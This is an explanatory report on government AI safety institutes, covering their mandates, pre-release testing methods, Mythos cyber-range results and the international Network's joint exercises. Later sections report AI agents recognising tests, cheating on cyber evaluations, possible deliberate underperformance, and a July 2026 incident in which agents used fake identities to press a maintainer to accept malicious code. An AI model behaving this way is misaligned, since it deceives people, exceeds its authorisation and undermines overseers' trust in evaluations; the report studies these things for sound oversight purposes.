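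| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None | Funding and carrying out safety research | None known |
| France | Defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry | January 2025 | Staff of four existing bodies | None of its own | Coordinating evaluation and security research | None known |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced November 2025, to open in early 2026 | A$29.9 million | None | Assessing risks, advising regulators on gaps in the law | None known |
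| Kenya | Ministry responsible for digital technology | Joined the Network in November 2024 without a separate institute | Ministry staff | None as an institute | Representing Kenya in joint work | None known |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Legally unclear before a model reaches the EU market |
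| India | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Announced January 2025 | Part of the IndiaAI Mission | None | Commissioning research suited to Indian languages and conditions | None known |
| Germany | Not settled | Decision taken June 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Analysing advanced models, developing common standards | Not settled |

The budgets are hard to compare, because some cover one year and others several, and some fund much more than AI safety, but the differences are large. Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, roughly a tenth of the British budget. An institute of that size can do good research on a few subjects, but it could hardly test every leading model for every severe risk.

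The institutes differ even more in their access to models. The British and American institutes regularly get access to models before their public release, while most of the others have to work mainly with models already released. They can still find problems in a released model, especially in languages such as Korean or Swahili, but by then millions of people may be using it.

Sources differ on which bodies count as institutes. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) includes Kenya among the countries that have established one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists Kenya among ten members that NIST calls "government bodies", a looser term that fits Kenya better. That list does not include India or Germany.

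The EU AI Office is the hardest to classify because it employs technical staff who evaluate models, as the institutes do, but also enforces a law. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses a request from the AI Office could be fined and lose access to the European market, whereas one that refuses a request from the UK institute risks bad publicity.

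### Is China's association a counterpart?

China has no single government institute for frontier AI safety. In February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese experts and organisations presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry.

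The association is a fairly good counterpart for discussions, since it gives foreign officials and scientists someone to invite to meetings and several of the people behind it are respected in China and abroad. It is much weaker as a counterpart for testing. In its first months it mainly represented China in international discussions and had no testing programme of its own comparable to the British one. Some of its members evaluate models, but the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy also build them, so they are not independent of developers in the way a government tester should be.

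The association also lacks the state's power over AI companies, which belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese officials can therefore keep a product from the public, which British and American testers cannot do. But much of the assessment concerns political content and other forbidden speech, so a chatbot could pass it and still be good at hacking. A foreign institute that wanted to cooperate on severe risks would probably need to work with the association's members on the science and seek any commitment from the government.

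### What kind of institute should Germany build?

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (DE-AISI). The issue had gained attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model capable of hacking, against the country's banks. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute, but Wählisch argues that its mandate and its relations with other agencies matter far more than its location.

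Germans disagree about how much a national AI safety institute should cover. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a research body that concentrates on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty and stays out of regulation. Researchers from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the institute to also cover social questions such as privacy, human oversight and how employers, hospitals and the police use AI.

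A narrow remit makes sense for a small institute. Few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and they would have less time for this if the institute also had to review recruitment software. Regulators already exist for data protection and discrimination, but they may not be able to examine a model themselves. If the technical experts all work on catastrophic risks, an unfair welfare algorithm could go unnoticed even though it is unlawful and already hurting people. A government could reduce this problem by letting other regulators borrow the institute's staff, without making the institute responsible for every social effect of AI.

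The next choice is how closely to work with the intelligence agencies. Testers need some of what these agencies know. Knowing where real terrorists have failed in making a weapon, for example, helps testers judge whether a model's help is dangerous, but nobody can publish that information. Secrecy also makes the findings harder to check, and foreign governments may hesitate to send sensitive material to a body that looks like part of a spy agency. The agencies also break into other countries' computers, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to them as well as dangerous.

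Dependence on developers is harder to avoid. The UK institute recruits heavily from the companies it tests, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as staffed by former OpenAI and Google employees. Most people with the necessary skills have worked for a developer, so a ban on hiring them would leave an institute short of expertise. Rules on shareholdings and on returning to a former employer would be more practical.

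Some of the dependence is financial. Britain's October 2026 package pays for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, alongside up to £200 million in credits for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be worth less than their listed price, since they cost the companies less than that to supply. Even so, a public lab that gets up to twice as much from two companies as from the government will find it awkward to criticise them.

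An institute can also create risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet while nobody was actively monitoring them. Wählisch credits the institute with disclosing the episode and wants DE-AISI to have continuous monitoring and an independent process for reviewing serious incidents. Without these safeguards, developers could complain that government testers demand more care than they take themselves.

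Finally, a new government may want to change its institute. Wählisch cites the 2025 renaming of the American institute to show how easily this can happen, and recommends stable funding, open research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Germany could put these protections into law. Britain and the United States set up their institutes by ministerial decision, which was faster but made them easier to redirect.

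### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The best argument for separating testing from regulation is that it lets developers be more candid. A developer that shows an unfinished model to a regulator may be handing over evidence for a future fine, so its lawyers will tell it to share as little as possible. It can speak more freely to researchers who have no power to punish it. British testers have learned about companies' methods and unfinished models this way, and have often been able to report weaknesses while there was still time to fix them.

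Keeping research separate from regulation also lets tests change faster. A regulator has to follow formal procedures and defend its decisions in court, so it tends to settle on a test and keep it, while researchers can drop a test as soon as newer models make it obsolete. Separation also removes a reason to withhold bad results. An official who has approved a model may be slow to publish a later finding that it was dangerous, because the finding would show that the approval was a mistake.

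Bitkom has an interest in preferring an institute without regulatory powers, because its members would have to comply with any new rules, but its argument may still be right. If developers tell the EU's AI Office, which has regulatory powers, much less than they tell the UK institute, the case for separating institutes from regulators will look stronger. The AI Office has had its full powers only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge.

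The objection is that companies can ignore a tester that has no powers. Wählisch points out that if the UK institute finds a dangerous capability, it cannot delay the release, require better safeguards or demand more testing. It may also soften its criticism, because a company it offends could stop cooperating. Companies can mention in their reports that a government body tested a model without revealing what it found or whether it considered their response adequate, and readers may mistake this for approval.

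Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, agree that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and say that only legislation could change this. Developers' cooperation can also depend on their own government, as Britain found when it temporarily lost early access to American models in 2026. They mainly propose giving the institute more work that does not need early access, such as setting requirements for private British firms that evaluate AI and developing ways to verify what AI companies and agents have done. They also warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks. These proposals would make the institute more useful if it lost access again, but would not give it more influence over a developer about to release a dangerous model.

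The UK institute's record suggests that developers do listen to it, at least on some matters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out. Companies have good reason to fix such flaws, since a fix often costs far less than a scandal. They have much less reason to accept advice that would delay a profitable product by several months, which is when a government would most want them to listen to its testers.

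Wählisch proposes settling in advance which authority can demand corrective action after a serious finding, when the cybersecurity agency, the network regulator or the European AI Office must become involved, and when to inform the public. Germany is well placed to do this because the AI Office already has powers over developers that sell in Europe. DE-AISI could remain a research body and send its evidence to authorities that can act on it.

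Aviation is a model for separating these jobs without making the investigators weak. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules for airlines. The board can compel people to hand over evidence, and the transport secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days. An AI institute could have similar rights to see a model and to receive a public answer, while a regulator decided whether the model could go on sale. Developers would be somewhat less candid than they are in voluntary testing. The arrangement would work best in the United States, where most leading developers are. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer that objected could release the model everywhere else first.

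## How does an institute test a model before release?

An institute tests a model before release under a voluntary agreement with the developer. Testers have from a few days to several weeks to find out whether the model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. The test ends with a report, which may never be made public. Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, but proving that it lacks one is practically impossible. The UK institute does not certify any model as safe.

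### What developers agree to

The US centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, covered access to new models before and after release. They also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements are not legally binding.

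On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also cover models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the testing can happen in classified environments. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased.

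The centre's 2024 agreements were meant to advance "safe and trustworthy" AI. The newer ones focus on national security and are also meant to help officials understand how American AI compares with foreign competitors. The centre has renegotiated its earlier agreements along the same lines, so the 2024 terms may no longer fully describe what Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

Britain relies on similar arrangements. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a December 2025 research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It also lists a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards, which was announced on the same day as the American one.

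### How much of the model testers see

Ordinary users get a model with the developer's safeguards in place. Testers with only this access can't easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it. They need a version with fewer safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version intended for release to measure how well the safeguards work.

The institutes' access to models was probably shallower at first than it is now. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the first version of that model, argues that the UK institute had probably received only the most superficial access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything more. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post infers a lot from Anthropic's silence, but the concern is reasonable, because users have far more time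 than testers and may later find abilities that a brief test missed.

### Choosing the models and the risks

The fullest public account of the procedure is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. At that time the institute chose models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It tested whether they could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, how they might affect society, whether they could act autonomously, and whether their safeguards had weaknesses.

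Testers then work out how an ability could lead to harm. If they are worried about an amateur, for instance, their questions should resemble an amateur's, and the institute suggests taking questions from recorded conversations with amateurs. Testers also need to cover each step of the attack they have in mind, because a model that is bad at one kind of hacking may be good at another.

Testing the harmful act would often be too dangerous. Testers can instead set a harmless task that requires similar skills, but they have to check with specialists that it is a good substitute. In 2024 the institute was still aiming to decide in advance which results would put a model above a capability threshold. Unless this is decided in advance, officials can argue after a bad result that the threshold should have been higher.

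### The main kinds of test

The quickest method is an automated question set. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two private sets on biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60% higher than this human baseline. In biology, a score 60% above the baseline would be about 61%.

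Another language model usually grades the answers, using a marking scheme written by specialists. The institute compares these marks with those of human experts. Automated grading makes it easy to ask many questions, but answering an exam question is quite different from helping somebody in a laboratory, and the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

Testers give AI agents longer tasks and a "scaffold", software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. In cybersecurity, these tasks are often capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to score because the agent either finds the hidden information or doesn't. A cyber range is more realistic because it simulates a whole computer network, so the agent has to combine many skills over a long attack.

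In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model themselves instead of using a fixed set of questions. A specialist might ask for help with each step of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Specialists can follow up on surprising answers, but their time is expensive and they usually try each scenario only once.

Finally, a human uplift study measures how much better people do with a model than without it. In one such study, non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have, not 47%. Carrying out a feasible protocol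 is harder than writing one, because it also takes equipment and practical skill.

These methods take very different amounts of time, so the institute planned to start with the quick ones and use the slower ones only if the quick ones found something.

| Tier | When to use it | Methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To look for possible concerns in many areas | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
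| Standard | When the first results suggest a relevant increase in capability | More tailored tests, manual exploration, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | After a large increase in capability or a worrying finding | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks |

In every tier, testers must do some elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They may rewrite the instructions, give the model better tools or train it further for the task. They refine these methods on different tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise they could tune the model to the test and overestimate its abilities.

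### What the developer and the public learn

The institutes tell developers about the weaknesses they find so that a company can, for instance, improve its safeguards against a particular attack, but the public learns much less. In February 2024, the British technology industry association techUK (2024) explained that the UK institute would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. Almost two years later, the AI Security Institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies.

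Institutes have good reason to keep the questions secret, as with the classified American tests, since a question about weapons might itself reveal useful information. They have less reason to withhold the scores. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from more than 30 systems to show general trends and deliberately avoids comparing developers. A customer could learn from it that safeguards vary between models, but not which models have weaker ones.

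In 2026 the institute published more results about named models. But openness still depends partly on companies, whether governments or others do the testing. In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's publication about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

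### The first joint tests

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access to them. Their first published results covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested before Anthropic released it. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, as they were then called) tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so the tests were joint only in a loose sense. The institutes summarised their findings in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and also published a longer technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, software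 and safeguards. As well as asking the model questions, the testers gave it access to bioinformatics tools, which are software for analysing biological data.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described "significant shortcomings" in the biology and safeguard results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* and argued that they showed the value of the testers' work. Anthropic had already released the model by then. The published results could inform the next release, but they came too late to affect public debate about this one.

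In December the two institutes published a test of OpenAI's o1 that covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The two exercises therefore don't allow a full comparison of the two models. More comparable testing would need common methods. The Network has begun to set these out in its first best-practice guidance, which is described in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

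### What tests found in 2025 and 2026

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how quickly models improved in the institute's first two years. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. In cybersecurity, models went from solving just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to about half, and in 2025 one completed an expert-level task for the first time.

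The institute also tested abilities that a model would need to escape human control. Success rates on simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, so the results show more about what a model could do if told to than about what it is likely to do.

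The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is probably the most informative published test of a single model. The testers first used capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

The institute then gave the model a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from gathering basic information to gaining full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

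The attack was easier than it would be in practice because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is little evidence of how well it would attack the equipment itself.

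These findings went out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute has also shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

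Outsiders have questioned how exceptional Mythos is. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, mentions the objection that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos on various cyber tests. The institute's own tests give this objection some support, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its cyber ranges.

### How well safeguards hold

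The institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but some safeguards have become much harder to defeat. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards for certain malicious requests. An increase of that size would turn a 15-minute job into ten hours of work, which would put off many casual users but probably not a state's hackers.

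Protection has also improved unevenly across developers and types of request, so a model that reliably refuses questions about biological weapons might be less reliable at refusing requests for help with fraud. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the overall progress as "huge strides", which is fair for the best-protected models but could mislead readers about the rest.

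### What can a failed attack prove?

Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 60 times, and it fails every time. It is tempting to conclude that the model can't do it. But if the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

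(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 5%, or about one success in 20 attempts, though it may well be much lower or zero. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible rate.

| Failures, with no successes | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
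|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attacker can keep trying after a failure. If a model succeeds at a harmful task 1% of the time, testers who make 60 attempts will see no successes more than half the time, while an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one. A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring when one success is enough to do serious harm, as with a virus.

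The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. For most results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute ran each task ten times per model. Sixty attempts might be ten attempts at each of six tasks, which gives less information about a model's general ability than 60 different tasks would. The 5% limit applies only to the method the testers used, and a better way of prompting the model could succeed much more often.

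Successes are easier to interpret. One complete run through The Last Ones shows that Mythos Preview could do it under those conditions. Its success rate is still uncertain, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, but two equally capable models could easily differ by that much by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

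### Why a test can miss a danger

The most obvious problem is a shortage of time. The tiers save time only if the quick tests catch the first signs of danger. If an automated test misses an ability, nobody starts the slower work that might have found it, and the institute said in 2024 that it did not know how often this would happen. Testers also often receive a near-final version that the developer may keep changing, and the Mythos results show how much can change between versions.

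Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is. The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities. It limited each attempt on its cyber ranges to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. An attacker with more money could let the model run longer. Later scaffolds may also give a model abilities that nobody could have tested at release.

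A model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. In April 2026 the institute reported on an AI agent in a closed test environment. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the history of the research. A model that can do this could, in principle, behave well only during tests. The institute has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of them doing so of their own accord.

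Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. An agent that gets the answer by an unintended shortcut may lack the skill the testers wanted to measure. But finding shortcuts is also useful to a hacker, so testers need to read what the agent did before they decide how to count the result.

### When the test itself goes wrong

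The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains the causes of its July 2026 accident, which happened during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs on two cyber ranges. The testers had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in all, aimed at real people and organisations.

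In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. The institute found no resulting harm, but its staff learned what was happening only when general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. They stopped the runs within about an hour.

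Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about a fifth). This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model normally misbehaves. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that no legitimate solution existed, which may have pushed the agents toward illegitimate ones. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

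The institute cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models will recognise when they are being tested. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a simulation might do something to real people that it would otherwise avoid.

After the accident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, with monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access. Stricter limits make tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers can use the whole internet.

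### Do developers change anything because of a test?

Developers fix weaknesses in their safeguards. The vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding are the best evidence that testing helps developers. It is harder to tell how much the institutes have contributed to the overall improvement in safeguards, because developers also do their own red-teaming.

Public examples of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings are much harder to find. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview isn't a clear example, because the company announced the restricted model before the institute published its results. Private findings might have influenced the decision, but the public record does not show that they did. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out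 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

A test can be worthwhile even if the developer changes nothing, because it gives everyone else time to prepare. The institute used its Mythos results to urge organisations to install security updates, control who can access their systems and keep good records of activity. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, similarly said in September 2026 that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*).

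### Risks that arise before the release test

A test shortly before release comes too late for some dangers. By then the developer may have been using the model for months to write code or do research, often with more access to internal systems than a customer would have. If the model breaks into another company's network during that time, as an OpenAI model did, even a perfect release test could not have prevented it.

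On 12 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The institute warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. It proposes working with developers and other technical bodies, including the US centre, on better practices and controls. These could later become formal standards, though the institute is not asking for the power to impose them.

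The institute had already started to examine AI use inside companies. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that developers use to watch their own AI agents. In September it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attempts to tamper with software that other people rely on, and did so more often than the company's earlier models. Such tests measure what a model does with the access it has, and developers could run them long before they plan a release.

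The need for earlier checks grows as companies use AI to build their next models. The institute wrote in its November letter to the prime minister that there is evidence this is speeding up development. Burnham responded by suggesting that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. An expert there could examine a model during training and before the company's staff begin to rely on it. But the expert would need the company's permission to work there, and the parliamentary committee lists weak controls on training and internal use among the gaps it wants the government to close.

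## What does the international network of institutes do?

The Network helps the technical bodies of ten governments compare how they test AI models. Its members published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In 2026 they published a list of points they agree on and a guide to one kind of evaluation. The Network does not certify models or control what developers release.

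### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network began as an idea in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul Declaration. The ten countries and the EU that had endorsed the declaration announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. They listed possible steps, such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, sharing information about what models can do, and monitoring harms and safety incidents.

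Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and were potential members of the network, but neither was included when it launched. In September 2024, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the US secretaries of commerce and state, confirmed that Kenya would be the final member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

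The members launched the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement describes them as "technical organisations" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They chose four areas of work: safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many kinds of participants.

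NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* reports that governments and philanthropies committed more than $11 million at the launch to research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and recordings that impersonate real people. The United States pledged $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies support, added $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. The $11 million total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The pledges did not give the Network a budget, and little of the research they fund concerns weapons or loss of control.

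### How the members run it

The United States was the first chair, and the members left the details of governance to be discussed at the launch. Britain took over as Network Coordinator in December 2025. Members usually meet alongside a summit or a research conference. Since meeting in San Francisco, they have met in Vancouver (July 2025), San Diego (December 2025) and Seoul (July 2026), and had also planned to meet at the New Delhi summit.

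The Network has no treaty, permanent secretariat or power to inspect anything. Britain can arrange meetings and draft documents, but it cannot make another member run a test or share a result, and the Network cannot demand a model from a developer. This lack of power also makes it easy to remain a member. For example, the United States took no part in the third testing exercise but hosted the next meeting.

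The lack of powers also affects what members test together. Every model they have named in their joint exercises was already public. The British and American institutes tested unreleased models, such as the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under their own agreements with the developers.

| Exercise | Published | Models | Languages | Main tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to 14 | Maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
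| Multilingual and cybersecurity | February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | About 700 prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking; hacking tasks | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia; United Kingdom for hacking |
| Agents | July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 9 | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia for hacking |

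### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions with a method of scoring. The institutes chose school maths problems (GSM8K), a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text (SQuAD2.0), and a test of knowledge in 14 languages (MMMLU). They knew the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to compare their testing methods rather than learn anything new about Llama.

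In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the scores they obtained still differed by more than five percentage points.

| Institute | Maths problems | Reading comprehension (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
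| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how the software extracted the model's final answer and how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although the model had not changed. If a government had set a threshold at 90%, Singapore's first result would have placed the model below it, while the other two teams' results would have placed it above.

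The American team's reading score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's because the American team told the model to reason before answering and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The scores use F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. Both scores are valid, but they reflect different amounts of effort put into the prompt. The higher score is usually more relevant to severe risks, because a determined attacker will make that effort.

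Only the American institute ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team gave it examples of reasoning in English for every question, so it might have done better with examples in each language.

### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Members published a summary of the second exercise on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of its multilingual part. The institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions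 or safeguards.

Singapore put the prompts to Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another language model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language then graded it again. The human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The results do not show which model got which score.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The gap was much larger for jailbreaking. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

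The automated grader was often wrong. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to accept harmful answers because they began with a warning. In one French test, a model told to keep a password secret refused to reveal it, but added that the password was not "Delta012", which was the actual password. The grader judged that the secret was safe.

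Japan's figures show how much this can change a finding. For each model, people and the automated grader judged the same 400 answers:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (7.5%) | 11 (2.8%) |

If the human grades are right, an institute that relied on the automated grader would have reported half the true rate of unsafe answers for the first model and about a third for the second. The grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer. The human graders could see its verdicts, which may have influenced them. They might otherwise have disagreed with it more.

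Differences in language and law caused other problems. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay translator used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's graders pointed out that a prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violations in Canada, where the poem was already out of copyright. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and some of its other answers were gibberish. Graders marked many of these as harmless because they contained nothing anyone could use.

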